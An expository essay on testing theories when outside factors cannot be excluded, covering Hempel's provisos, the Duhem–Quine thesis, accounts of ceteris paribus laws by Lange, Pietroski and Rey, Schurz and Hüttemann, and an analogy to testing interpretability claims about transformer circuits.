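# Testing theories and interpretability claims when outside factors cannot be excluded

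## What a test assumes about outside factors

To test a theory, a researcher derives a prediction from it and compares the prediction with what happens. The prediction nearly always depends on nothing else interfering. Economists expect the price of a good to rise when demand rises and supply stays the same, but an earthquake or a legal price cap can stop it from rising. Economic writers have long marked this assumption with the Latin phrase *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal"; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces the usage to 1295. A tester can rule out particular disturbances one at a time but can hardly ever show that none remain, so failed and successful predictions both need careful interpretation. The same difficulty arises in research on neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. Researchers explain a network's behaviour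 by a handful of its parts, but they test the explanation while very many other parts are running.

### Hempel's magnet

The standard example of the problem comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel's *Provisoes* (1988). A physicist sees iron filings clinging to a metal bar and concludes that the bar is a magnet. According to the theory of magnetism, the parts of a magnet are magnets too, so if she breaks the bar in two, the poles of the halves will attract or repel each other. She therefore predicts that if she hangs the halves close together at the same height on long thin threads, she will see them turn until they lie in a straight line.

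If a bar magnet is broken in two and the halves are hung close together on thin threads, a physicist might use the theory of magnetism to predict that they will turn to form a straight line. A strong magnetic field from elsewhere could turn them parallel to each other instead, and a strong draught would also spoil the result. Neither outcome counts against the theory, which does not guarantee still air or the absence of other magnets. The prediction also assumes that the halves turn only under the magnetic forces they exert on each other. Hempel called this kind of assumption a proviso. It concerns one application of a theory and claims that only the factors the physicist has taken into account affect the outcome.

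The earlier steps of the argument also have gaps. If the physicist breaks the bar at a high temperature, the pieces may lose their magnetism, so even the step from "this is a magnet" to "its halves are magnets" depends on a proviso. The first step, from the filings to the magnet, is not a deduction, because filings would also cling to a lead bar smeared with glue or one lying on a board with a magnet hidden underneath. Hempel treated reasoning from data to theory as a separate problem and set it aside.

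In symbols, with ∧ for "and", the inference is:

T ∧ A ∧ P ⟹ O

T is the theory and O is the predicted observation. A stands for the auxiliary hypotheses, which are assumptions about instruments and starting conditions, such as that the bar is a magnet, the halves hang at the same height, and the threads barely resist twisting. (Hempel's own schema has a description of the starting conditions in place of A.) The auxiliary hypotheses describe the set-up, and P is the proviso that their description leaves out nothing that matters. Hempel stressed that whether the proviso holds depends on the world, not on how diligent the physicist was. Even if she has used all the evidence available to her, a magnet in the next room that nobody knows about will still make P false.

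Now suppose the halves do not line up. From logic alone, she can conclude only that at least one of T, A and P is false. Any further conclusion depends on what she knows from other sources.

| Known besides the failed prediction | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | At least one of T, A and P is false |
| A is true | T is false, or something interfered |
| A and P are true | T is false |
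| T and A are true | P is false: something interfered |

The last line requires grounds for T that do not come from this experiment. Without them, a physicist tempted to draw that conclusion would be using the theory to excuse its own failure. Imre Lakatos made this point in 1970 when arguing against the view that science advances by refuting theories.

A successful prediction does not prove the theory either, because something else could have produced the same result. An outside field that happened to run along the line between the two threads would turn both halves into that line even if they exerted no force on each other.

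### The Duhem–Quine thesis and Hempel's stronger claim

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made part of this point in 1906, long before Hempel. He argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction and reading off the result also require other theories, including theories of how the measuring instruments work. A failed prediction shows that there is at least one error among the hypothesis and these other theories, but not where it is.

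Duhem's best-known case is an experiment on light. The theory that light consists of fast particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault compared the speeds and found that light travels faster in air. Many thought this refuted the particle theory. Duhem replied that the result counted against a whole system of propositions, including assumptions about how water and air act on the particles. A physicist who cared enough about the particle theory could have changed those assumptions and still held that light consists of particles.

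In 1951, W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all beliefs. He described our beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, and argued that a clash with experience can lead to a change almost anywhere in the web. In his example, someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none can give up the belief, or decide that this is not Elm Street, that brick looks different from what they thought, or that they are hallucinating. Quine argued that observation alone does not force the choice, though he did not consider these responses equally sensible and thought that people favour small changes to beliefs they hold loosely.

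Philosophers call the shared idea the Duhem–Quine thesis. *Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter on the history of the debate, objects that the label suggests one thesis where there were two. The difference matters for testing theories, because Duhem's argument is enough to show that more than one assumption could be at fault when an experiment fails, and one can accept it without accepting Quine's view that even the laws of logic are open to revision. Kyle Stanford, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, also separates the problem of which assumption to blame from the problem of whether several rival theories might fit all the evidence equally well, and a tester can face either problem without the other.

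Hempel denied Duhem's view that a large enough bundle of hypotheses yields the prediction. A physicist could add to the theory of magnetism everything physics has established about air flow, heat and motion. The enlarged theory would cover how a draught pushes a hanging magnet, but it would not include the assumption that no draught is blowing in her laboratory this afternoon, or imply that it covers every kind of influence. Even a comprehensive theory therefore entails no observation until someone adds a proviso for the case at hand.

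The deduction is valid if the proviso is added as another auxiliary hypothesis. But as Earman and Roberts (1999) point out in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, Hempel's argument depends on what it takes to express the proviso. Hempel divided the vocabulary of a science into terms that scientists already understood before the theory, such as "metal bar" and "thread", and terms that the theory introduced, such as "magnetic pole". The claim that no stray magnetic field is present needs terms of the second kind. Nobody can state it by talking only about bars, threads and straight lines, so nobody can check it just by looking at them. A physicist who sweeps the room with a magnetic field detector is already relying on much of the theory she means to test.

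### Why probabilities do not help

One obvious response is to weaken the prediction. Perhaps the theory implies only that the halves will *probably* line up, which allows for an occasional draught. Rudolf Carnap proposed something similar in 1956 for the rules that connect theoretical terms with observations. Scientists apply these rules with the escape clause "unless there are disturbing factors", and Carnap took the clause as a sign that the connection is probabilistic.

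Hempel objected that no theory contains the probabilities this would require. To derive "the halves will line up with probability 0.95", the physicist would need to know how often draughts, stray fields and other disturbances occur where magnets hang on threads. The theory of magnetism does not include these frequencies, and nobody would think it incomplete without them. She could count the draughts in her own laboratory, but the figure would describe only that laboratory. To use it for the next trial, she would have to assume that nothing had changed the frequency in the meantime, and this assumption is another proviso. Hempel thought the same held for less exact subjects, such as the psychology that links states of mind to behaviour.

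### How much of a proviso can be written down

An earlier example suggests that no one can write out a proviso that excludes every disturbance. In *A Note on Prediction and Deduction*, Canfield and Lehrer (1961) considered the law that a thread breaks when it carries more weight than its tensile strength allows. If a magnet is held above an iron weight, the thread may survive because the magnet cancels the pull. One can add "and no magnet is present" to the law, but something else might then save the thread, so the law needs another clause, and so on without end. Canfield and Lehrer concluded that if a prediction had to follow deductively from laws and starting conditions, scientific prediction would be impossible. Since scientists do make predictions, deduction cannot be the right account of how they do it.

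The proviso is easier to state for the motion of planets and stars. To predict the paths of two stars that circle each other, an astronomer uses Newton's law of gravitation and the second law of motion, f = ma. Computing the gravitational force from the masses and the distance requires no proviso. Computing the acceleration from that force does, because other forces might also act on the stars, such as electric, magnetic or frictional forces, radiation pressure, or even, Hempel added, the influence of angels or devils. Listing them all seems hopeless, but the astronomer doesn't need to, because f in the second law stands for the *total* force on a body, whatever its sources. The proviso is that the total force on each star equals the gravitational force from the other.

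This works because the theory has a quantity through which every disturbance must act. If the second law is true, a factor that changes neither the total force nor the mass cannot change the acceleration, so the astronomer does not need to know what such factors might be. Canfield and Lehrer could make part of the same repair. If they stated their law in terms of the net pull on the thread, they would not need to exclude the magnet or a hand supporting the weight from below. But a treatment that strengthened the fibres could still keep the thread from breaking without changing the net pull.

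We can state a proviso without knowing that it is true. Hempel noted that whoever computes the total force must still assume that the sum includes every relevant influence. Earman and Roberts grant that a theory may be false and that the world may contain factors it omits, but they regard this as ordinary scientific risk. They add that a physicist could, in principle, include in the theory a list of all the kinds of force. Their argument removes the worry that provisos are hopelessly vague, at least in mechanics, but the astronomer still has to find out what is pulling on the stars.

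### Conditions of application and exceptions

The planetary case also shows that the qualification belongs to the forecast rather than the law. Physicists intend Newton's second law to hold without exception. An astronomer adds the assumption that no other forces act to derive a forecast for one pair of stars. If a third body drifts past, the forecast fails, but this doesn't count against the law. Earman and Roberts call such a qualification a condition of application.

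Earman and Roberts contrast a condition of application with a qualification that a law needs in order to be true. Their example, from the philosopher Marc Lange, is the law that a heated metal bar expands in proportion to the change in temperature. If someone hammers on the ends of the bar while it heats, it may not expand. The law as stated is therefore false, because its conditions can be met without the predicted expansion. It needs an exception clause, but it is hard to write one that doesn't leave the law either still false or empty. Earman and Roberts call an exception clause a "proviso proper", which can be confusing because Hempel's provisos are all conditions of application.

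This confusion led Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, to take Hempel's paper to make it plausible that there are no strict laws of nature anywhere. Earman and Roberts reply that the laws in Hempel's astronomical example are strict, and they cite Einstein's law of gravitation as another that physicists state without a qualifying clause. They do think that exceptions are unavoidable outside fundamental physics, for instance in economics. Eliot (2011), in *Hempel's Provisos and Ceteris Paribus Clauses*, argues that the two difficulties can't be separated so cleanly and belong to a single cluster of problems.

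A tester cannot tell from a failed prediction alone whether a condition for applying the law was missing or the law has an exception. If a condition was missing, the tester looks for the factor that interfered and repeats the experiment without it, whereas an exception means rewriting the law.

### Neural networks and claims about their parts

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Engineers design the outline of these calculations, but an automatic training process sets most of the numbers in them, so nobody writes down how the finished network does any particular task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the calculations.

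Most current language models are transformers, a design that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the design as a set of parts that share a running total. For each token the network keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Each part computes a new list from the current total and adds its result. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the total after layer L is

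h_L = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

where h_0 encodes the input token and each further term is what one block has added. The number or list of numbers that a part produces on a given input is its activation. What counts as a part depends on the study. It may be a whole block, an attention head or a single neuron, which is one number inside an MLP. Because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, many researchers work with features instead: patterns across many numbers that correspond to one concept.

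A circuit is a subset of these parts, and the connections between them, that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. One well-understood circuit completes repeated sequences, such as continuing the tokens A B C A B with C. In a small transformer with two layers and no MLPs, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. A second head, called an induction head, attends from the final B to the position of C, because that position holds information about an earlier B, and raises the score of C as the next token.

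To test such an account, researchers intervene. In an ablation they replace a part's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and let the rest of the calculation run on. In activation patching they put in the activation that the same part had on a different input. Either way, the effect of a set of parts S on an input x is

effect(S, x) = M(x) − M(x with S replaced)

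where M is a score for the behaviour, for instance how strongly the model prefers C to other tokens. If the account of the induction circuit is right, ablating the head that copies information forward should bring the score down.

A claim in interpretability is more than a description of something inside the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, compare it to an explanation in biology, which names the parts of a mechanism and shows how their organised activity produces a phenomenon. On their view, researchers cannot settle what a part does by inspecting it alone and must establish what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole system. A claim about that contribution can be refuted, but *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that many current mechanistic interpretations still fall short of the standard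 of a falsifiable hypothesis.

Claims about circuits face a problem analogous to Hempel's. Such a claim names a few parts of a network, but its predictions concern the output of the whole network, so the other parts can prevent the predicted result or produce it for another reason, much as a draught can with the magnets. The choice of inputs can do the same, for example if A B C is a stock phrase that the model would complete even without the repetition.

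The analogy has limits, because nothing in a network is hidden the way a magnet in the next room is. Researchers can list every part, read every activation and run the same input again with one change. The running total resembles Newton's total force, since both add up all the contributions. However, every later part takes the running total as its input, so removing one contribution changes many of the others. Researchers can't check everything, because there are too many possible interactions and inputs.

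Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, reach a similar diagnosis from a statistical perspective, listing assumptions that a causal claim based on activation patching needs. One is that the parts under study account for all the causal pathways to the behaviour. Another is that patching does not switch on a dormant parallel circuit. Both function as provisos because they exclude contributions from the rest of the network. Lin and Liu also list the assumption that the score M measures the behaviour in question, which is closer to an auxiliary hypothesis about an instrument.

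They then examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section setting out such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The sample is small, they picked the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. A follow-up with two coders and thirty papers again found no such section, but it adds little on this point because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details.

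## Writing an exception clause that leaves the claim testable

Writing down an assumption helps a tester only if some result could still count against the claim. This is hard to ensure when the claim itself has exceptions. For example, the law that a metal bar expands when heated can fail if someone hammers on the ends.

### Lange's dilemma

Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, argued that stating such a law leads to a dilemma, which he found in Hempel's paper. The law gives the bar's change in length as

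ΔL = k × L₀ × ΔT

where L₀ is the original length, ΔT is the change in temperature and k is a constant for the metal. A steel bar one metre long should grow by about 1.2 millimetres when its temperature rises by 100 °C. If the law covers every heated bar, a single hammered bar shows that it is false.

A physicist could add "provided nobody is hammering on the bar". She would still have to exclude bars held in a rigid casing. She would also have excluded some bars that obey the law, since soft taps on a bar lying on a frictionless surface only push it along. Further corrections would run into the same trouble, so she may prefer a general clause: the bar expands by this amount unless something interferes. But if "interferes" means only "keeps the bar from expanding by this amount", the law comes to this:

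Every heated bar expands by k × L₀ × ΔT, or it does not.

No measurement could count against that. It would be just as true if k were ten times too large.

Lange thought that accepting the law as false, and concluding that science has discovered very few laws, would ignore how scientists use such laws to explain events and to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. Earman and Roberts think the heated bar has an easier solution, because physicists who state the law already assume that no external stress acts on the bar. Once they write this down, they need no open-ended clause. "Stress" covers both hammers and casings, much as "total force" covered every pull on Hempel's stars. Economists have no such term for earthquakes, panics and price caps, so they still face the dilemma.

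### Comparative, exclusive, definite and indefinite clauses

"Other things being equal" has more than one meaning, and the evidence needed to test a claim depends on which meaning it uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Gerhard Schurz's 2002 classification of these meanings.

A comparative clause requires other factors to stay the same between two cases. The claim is that increasing X changes Y if every variable that X does not influence keeps its value. For example, heating a gas increases its volume if the pressure on it stays the same. The volume is then proportional to the absolute temperature, so warming the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin should expand it by a tenth. The average speed of the molecules also rises, but the clause allows this because temperature influences speed, and holding speed fixed would block the process by which heat expands the gas.

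A comparative clause may be all that a law needs if its causes simply add up. A body's acceleration is

a = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / m

where the f's are the forces on it along one line and m is its mass. Increasing f₁ by some amount d raises the acceleration by d/m, whatever the other forces are. Schurz proved that a comparative law holds without restriction exactly when the causes do not interact, in a technical sense that he defined. Most causes in even moderately complex systems do interact. If a plant's growth depended on water multiplied by light, extra water would do nothing in the dark, and holding the darkness constant would not help. The law about water would also have to exclude darkness. The gas law has a similar restriction, since it holds only for gases that are close to ideal.

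An exclusive clause requires disturbing factors to be absent. For example, planets move in ellipses if no force acts on them except the sun's gravity. A constant pull from another planet would still spoil the ellipse, so it is not enough for other forces to stay constant. Lipton, in *All Else Being Equal* (1999), points out that no planet actually moves in an ellipse, because other planets and non-gravitational forces always have some influence. An astronomer therefore cannot test this law by finding a planet that meets the condition and observing its path.

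Exclusive clauses also differ in whether they can be written out in full. A definite clause specifies what must be absent, so the law becomes a strict one of the form "every A that also meets condition C is B". Earman, Roberts and Smith, in *Ceteris Paribus Lost* (2002), call such clauses "lazy" because a scientist who writes "other things being equal" instead is only saving effort. An indefinite clause excludes everything that would interfere. For example, "birds can fly unless something prevents them" has an indefinite clause, because the list of things that might prevent them (a broken wing, oil on the feathers, a cage) has no end. Lange's dilemma concerns indefinite clauses.

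| Claim | What the clause requires | Kind of clause |
|---|---|---|
| Heating a gas increases its volume | The pressure stays the same, and the gas is close to ideal | Comparative, with an exclusive restriction |
| Planets move in ellipses | No appreciable force acts except the sun's gravity | Exclusive and definite |
| Birds can fly | Nothing prevents it | Exclusive and indefinite |
| Rising demand raises the price | Supply stays the same, and no price cap, disaster or other disturbance interferes | Comparative and exclusive, with an indefinite part |

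A tester can satisfy a comparative clause, which requires other factors to be equal, without knowing what those factors are. Randomised experiments do this by balancing unknown factors between two groups. Balancing does not satisfy an exclusive clause, which requires other factors to be absent. For example, if two markets have the same price cap, the cap is balanced between them but can still stop the price from rising in both.

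### Fodor's completers

Fodor accepted that a science such as psychology cannot list the exceptions to its own laws, but he thought that a more basic science might. For example, psychologists may generalise that a person who wants something will take steps to get it, but a stroke may stop her. A psychology of beliefs and desires has no term for a burst artery, but neurology does, and neurologists can explain the exception.

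To make this precise, Fodor used the idea that a mental state such as wanting is a functional state, which means that its causes and effects define it. Different physical states of the brain could play that role, and each of them is a realiser of the mental state. For a law of the form "other things being equal, A leads to B", a completer is a further condition C that satisfies three requirements for a given realiser R:

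1. R and C together guarantee B.
2. R alone does not guarantee B.
3. C alone does not guarantee B.

For wanting a drink, C might include working nerves and muscles and no stronger desire. On a simple account, the law would be true if every realiser of A has a completer, and an exception would mean only that the completer was missing on that occasion.

Stephen Schiffer objected in 1991 that some realisers may have no completer. So many physical mechanisms could play the role of wanting a drink that at least one might never lead to drinking under any conditions. The law would then be false on this account, even if every other realiser reliably led to drinking.

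Fodor replied that a realiser without a completer for one law is harmless if it has completers for many other laws about the same mental state. Fischer Servi (2005), in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws*, explains that a state is the state it is because of its role in a network of laws, so a brain state that regularly failed to produce the effects of wanting would not be a realiser of wanting.

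This reply counts too many laws as true. Peter Mott's example is the law that, other things being equal, a thirsty person will eat salt. Probably no realiser of thirst has a completer for this absurd law, but it still counts as true because each realiser has completers for many genuine laws about thirst. Arnold Silverberg proposed also requiring that sufficiently many realisers have completers for the law in question. This excludes the law about salt. Earman and Roberts consider the amended account promising, but they share Silverberg's worry that "sufficiently many" is vague.

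A psychologist would also gain little from knowing that completers exist. Whenever her subject wants a drink but does not reach for it, she can suppose that some unknown condition in the brain was missing. To test the law, she needs a rule about which excuses she may accept.

### Pietroski and Rey's cheque

Under a rule Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in 1995, anyone who states a law with an exception clause promises to explain each exception by something independent of the law. They compared the clause to a cheque and said that if nobody can keep the promise, "the cheque was no good to begin with". Nobody has to list the possible disturbances in advance, because an explanation is needed only when an exception occurs.

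On their account, "other things being equal, As are Bs" has real content and is true if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are properties of a kind that can appear in laws. This excludes artificial properties, and perhaps those that essentially involve a particular place, time or object.
2. Every A is either B or subject to an independent factor that explains why it is not B.
3. The law applies to at least one actual case, in which it helps to explain B or an independent factor explains the absence of B.

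A factor is independent if it also explains something that neither follows logically from the exception nor depends causally on it. A price cap passes this test because it explains both why prices did not rise with demand and why the police fined a shopkeeper who charged more. A "mood of the market" that economists infer only from the price fails the test, and so does an undetected hammer that a physicist brings in only because her bar failed to expand.

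So the second condition rules out the emptiest excuses, and it resembles what scientists do when an experiment fails. But several philosophers found that absurd laws can satisfy all three conditions.

Earman and Roberts used the example that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. A glass marble does not conduct, and its molecular structure explains why. That structure also explains how the marble responds to heat, which is unrelated to its failure to conduct, so the explanation is independent. The same is true of every other nonconducting sphere.

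James Woodward's counterexample is the claim that all charged particles accelerate at n metres per second squared, where n can be any number. When a particle accelerates at some other rate, electric fields explain the difference, and a physicist can measure the fields separately. The conditions therefore allow a law for n = 5 and another for n = 500.

Schurz added the law that if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo. Usually she will see something else, such as a wall. The wall explains both why she sees no kangaroo and why her side of the street is in the shade.

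In each of these laws, A makes no difference to B. There is an explanation for why a marble doesn't conduct, but the marble's shape is not part of it. Earman and Roberts considered adding a requirement that A be relevant to B. They doubted that anyone could define relevance here without already relying on the idea of a law with exceptions, which would make the account circular.

Fischer Servi discusses another possible repair, which is to require that A and the interfering factor prevent B only in combination. This would exclude the marble, whose molecular structure prevents conduction regardless of its shape. But a stroke can stop a person from reaching for a drink whatever she wants, so the requirement would also exclude strokes, which are the kind of exception the psychological law's clause has to cover.

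### Schurz's proof that the conditions are almost empty

Schurz proved that these counterexamples are instances of a general result. Suppose that whenever B happens or fails to happen, a deterministic cause guaranteed that outcome, and scientists can identify the cause independently. Now choose any A that neither guarantees B nor rules it out. If a particular A is B, the second condition requires nothing more. If it is not B, a scientist can cite the cause that prevented B. The second condition therefore holds in both cases, although the argument used no connection between A and B. The other conditions add little, because they require only that A and B be ordinary properties and that the law apply to at least one case.

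The argument works equally well with "not B" in place of B, so the law that looking right shows a kangaroo and the law that looking right shows no kangaroo both pass.

In symbols, with ¬ for "not", Schurz showed that the three conditions amount to the following. For every A there is some further fact C about it such that

all (A ∧ C) are B, or all (A ∧ C) are ¬B.

This has some content, because it would be false in a world where B happened by chance, so the conditions are only almost empty. But for a law about A and B, it is too weak because it implies no connection between the two, and too strong because it requires determinism, which fails for random processes. A real tendency with some chance exceptions could fail the conditions that the kangaroo law passes.

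Woodward (2002), in *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law*, called the major accounts of such laws complete failures on their own terms. Earman, Roberts and Smith concluded that the phrase "ceteris paribus" in scientific writing only points to other, more respectable claims. Glymour, in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, was less pessimistic. He argued that evidence can verify or refute at least some of these claims in the limit, meaning that an investigator who keeps collecting evidence will eventually settle on the right answer, though she may never know she has.

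### Hüttemann's condition: vary the interference

Pietroski and Rey ask what explains each exception. Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, keeps that requirement and asks in addition what happens as the interference gets weaker. On his account, a scientist may accept "other things being equal, As are Bs" only with evidence that A would be enough for B if the disturbing factors were absent. To get this evidence, she must be able to determine how much each disturbance contributes. (Hüttemann reads these laws as claims about dispositions, but the test does not depend on that reading.)

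He illustrates the condition with two laws. One is Newton's first law, that every body stays at rest or keeps moving uniformly in a straight line unless forces compel it to change. The other, which he invented, is that every body rotates unless forces compel it to do otherwise. Both have the same exception clause, which protects them from simple refutation because a defender can blame some force for every exception. No one is likely to observe a body free of all forces, either. Yet physicists accept Newton's law and would reject the other.

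They can tell the two apart by experiment. Suppose a charged particle enters a uniform magnetic field at right angles to it. The particle moves in a circle of radius

r = mv / (qB)

where m is its mass, v its speed, q its charge and B the strength of the field. If "rotates" includes moving in a circle, a single look at this particle would seem to favour the invented law. Now the experimenter halves the field. The radius doubles, so the path is less curved, and with each further reduction it comes closer to a straight line. The particle's behaviour approaches Newton's law as the force gets smaller and moves away from the invented one. The experimenter never has to remove the field completely to see this.

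When scientists cannot vary the interference, they may be able to calculate its effect. The sun pulls a comet away from a straight path with an acceleration of GM/r², where M is the sun's mass, r is its distance from the comet and G is a constant. Astronomers cannot reduce the sun's mass, but they can put smaller values of M into the formula. As M approaches zero, so does the acceleration, and the calculated path straightens. The law that planets move in ellipses becomes testable in the same way. No planet follows an exact ellipse, but astronomers can calculate how far the other planets pull it off course. For Newton's first law, however, the calculation is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the interference. The calculation relies on Newton's second law, which already implies that a body free of forces does not accelerate, so support for these laws must come from other observations.

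Hüttemann's condition also handles Woodward's example of charged particles. In an electric field of strength E, a particle's acceleration is qE/m. If this is initially 8 metres per second squared and a physicist repeatedly halves the field, she will measure 4, then 2, then 1. Someone who believes in the law for n = 5 can still explain each exception, but the measurements approach zero instead of five. Only the law for n = 0 meets the condition, and that is Newton's first law applied to charged particles. One could instead treat the particle and a particular field as the system under study, so that only additional fields count as interference. Removing those additional fields also leaves one value for the acceleration and therefore one law.

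Hüttemann stresses that a law with an exception clause for interference can be tested only if the tester has first separated the system from what disturbs it. A glass marble, for example, does not conduct electricity. If its molecular structure counts as interference, then "removing" it means replacing the glass with something that conducts, and the absurd law that spherical objects conduct electricity seems to pass. If the structure is part of the system, nothing outside is interfering with the marble, so its failure to conduct shows that the law is false. Varying the supposed cause also helps, and Hüttemann regards this as part of confirming any law. A copper cube conducts just as a copper ball does, so being spherical makes no difference.

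### When interference can be neither varied nor calculated

Many sciences cannot meet the requirements of either method. An economist cannot repeat an earthquake at half its strength, the way an experimenter can turn down a magnetic field, to see whether prices follow demand more closely. She also has no law for how the effects of an earthquake and of rising demand combine, so she cannot subtract one from the other. Hüttemann grants that strict laws for combining influences probably do not exist in chemistry, biology or the less fundamental parts of physics. His account can still work there if scientists have local rules of thumb for how influences combine. Without such rules, an economist can give an independent explanation for the exception but has no evidence of what would have happened without the earthquake, so she is left with Pietroski and Rey's conditions and the counterexamples to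 them.

Unknown interference is even harder to handle. The philosopher Harold Kincaid suggested that a law gains support if its predictions improve as conditions get closer to those the clause requires. Earman and Roberts replied that a scientist cannot tell whether she is getting closer to conditions she cannot state, and that if she can state them, she should include them in the law and drop the clause. Hüttemann's examples answer part of this objection, because an experimenter can reduce one known disturbance after another without having a complete list. But reducing one disturbance to zero leaves the others in place. As the magnetic field fades, gravity still bends the particle's path slightly. An experimenter can allow for gravity if she knows about it, but otherwise she can learn from the remaining curve only that either her list of disturbances or the law is incomplete.

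Some exceptions have no removable cause. If a sparrow cannot fly because its feathers are oiled, cleaning them can show that it flies without the oil. Penguins cannot fly because of how their bodies are built, and without that build they would not be penguins, so the clause that exempts them needs some other justification.

### Lange's runner

Lange's answer to his dilemma was that a clause such as "unless something interferes" gets its content from what scientists already understand about interference. He described a person who claims that she can run a four-minute mile. When she tries and fails, she says she did not mean on this track. After the next failure, she says she did not mean on sunny Tuesdays in March. It soon becomes clear that she has not committed herself to anything. Lange compared her to fortune tellers who respond to each wrong prediction by mentioning a condition they had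 left out. Physicists do not state every condition either, but they agree on how to apply the law of thermal expansion, and they would all count hammering as interference before they measured the bar.

Earman and Roberts doubted that unspoken agreement is enough. The scientific community as a whole could quietly change what counts as interference to suit new data. Astrologers also defend their claims by appealing to an expert sense of when the rules apply.

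Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, replied that exact wording gives no guarantee either, because people can reinterpret exact words too. His example is the chemical law that every compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms replace aluminium atoms at random throughout the crystal. Polymers, which are long chains of identical small units, are another because the chains vary in length. If chemists wrote "unless the compound is a network solid, such as ruby, or a polymer" and then came across DNA, they could declare that DNA had been a polymer in their sense all along. Others could object that its units are not identical. Chemists who had written "unless it is like ruby or a polymer" could argue in the same way about whether DNA resembles the examples in the relevant respects. It does, because its length varies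 and some of its units can replace others.

Lange's reply shows that a clause can have definite content despite being vague, and that precision does not prevent abuse. The danger that Earman and Roberts describe remains, but scientists can make later changes easy to spot by publishing their examples of interference before the test. Lange also proposed that scientists must be able to judge whether a factor is interference without first looking at the result. In his view, they need to know only the factors that occur often enough, and have large enough effects, to matter for the law's intended use. The discoverers of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, did not know about the forces between molecules, but they could still use the law reliably at low pressures and high temperatures.

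A tester can judge an exception clause by asking:

1. What result would count against the claim with the clause attached?
2. Must each outside factor be absent, or only the same in the cases compared?
3. Did someone give examples of interference, and explain what makes other factors similar to them, before seeing the result?
4. Is there evidence of the interference besides the failed prediction?
5. As the interference gets weaker, in an experiment or a calculation, do the results approach the prediction?
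6. Does the result change when the supposed cause changes and everything independent of it stays the same?

The runner fails the first question, and the kangaroo law fails the fifth. If nobody can answer the fifth question, the exception may have a good explanation, but it does not support the law.

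## What a law with exceptions says, and how each reading is tested

Philosophers disagree about what a law with exceptions means, even when its exception clause is carefully worded. "Birds can fly" could mean that most birds fly, that every bird would fly if nothing stopped it, or that a particular mechanism enables birds to fly. A tester has to know which claim she is testing, because a penguin counts against the claim about every bird but not the claim about most birds.

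### Stability: what would still have been true

Marc Lange starts from how scientists use laws. An astronomer who asks where a comet would be today if it had started out faster assumes that the laws of motion would have been the same. Accidental facts seem to give less support for claims about what would have happened. If all the wires on a table happen to be copper, it doesn't follow that one more wire would have been copper.

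However, an accidental truth can sometimes survive a supposition that would make a law false. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, Lange supposes that copper had been an insulator. The wires on the table would still have been copper, but the law that copper conducts electricity would have been false. He therefore separates laws from accidents by considering whole sets of truths, each including everything that follows from its members. A set is stable if all its members would still have held under every supposition consistent with all of them.

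The laws of physics form a stable set, but a set that includes the fact about the wires does not. Suppose that the pears on a certain tree all happen to be ripe, and that the set leaves this fact out. Now imagine that either some wire had not been copper or some pear had not been ripe. This is consistent with the set, since an unripe pear would be enough to make it true. But there is no reason to think that the pears would have been different rather than the wires, so nobody can say that the wires would still all have been copper. (The set of all truths is stable too, but only because no false supposition is consistent with it.)

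For a science such as ecology, Lange relaxes the definition in two ways. A law only has to be accurate enough for the purposes of that science, and it only has to hold under the suppositions that interest that science. He illustrates this with the area law of island biogeography, the study of species living on separate patches of habitat:

S = cA^z

S is the number of species of some group, such as land birds, that an island holds once arrivals and extinctions balance. A is the island's area, and c and z are positive constants for that group of species and islands. If z is 0.3, an island with ten times the area has about twice as many species. The ecologists Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson explained the pattern by noting that a larger island supports larger populations, which are less likely to die out by chance, and that stray animals are more likely to reach it. The exception clause covers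 other major influences, such as distance from the mainland, since a small island near the mainland can have more species than a large remote one.

Lange's account gives different answers for different suppositions:

| Supposition | Does the area law have to hold? |
|---|---|
| The ancient continent of Gondwana had never broken up | Yes. Biogeographers want to know how species would then have spread. |
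| The Earth had no magnetic field, and cosmic rays prevented life | No. The field takes no interest in this. |
| Many species could navigate as well as aircraft | No. Other laws of the field exclude it, such as the law that remote islands have fewer species. |
| Farmers crowded the island with chickens | No. The field studies how species evolve and spread without human help. |

The area law would also still hold if some birds had organs that slightly weakened gravity, because small islands would still be small targets. Such organs would violate the laws of physics, so Lange concludes that the area law's status as a law does not depend on physics.

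An ecologist can't reassemble Gondwana, so she has to test the law on existing islands that differ in relevant ways and check whether the formula is accurate enough for a purpose such as planning nature reserves. The law would fail if many influences, such as currents, predators and the island's shape, mattered about equally, so that only a separate study of each island gave good predictions. Lange leaves open whether island biogeography has any laws.

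The main objection is that the definition is circular. Philosophers usually explain what would have happened by appealing to the laws, so they cannot also define laws by what would have happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lange replies that facts about what would have happened are basic and do not depend on laws. This may save the definition, but the ecologist still has to infer such facts from the islands she can visit.

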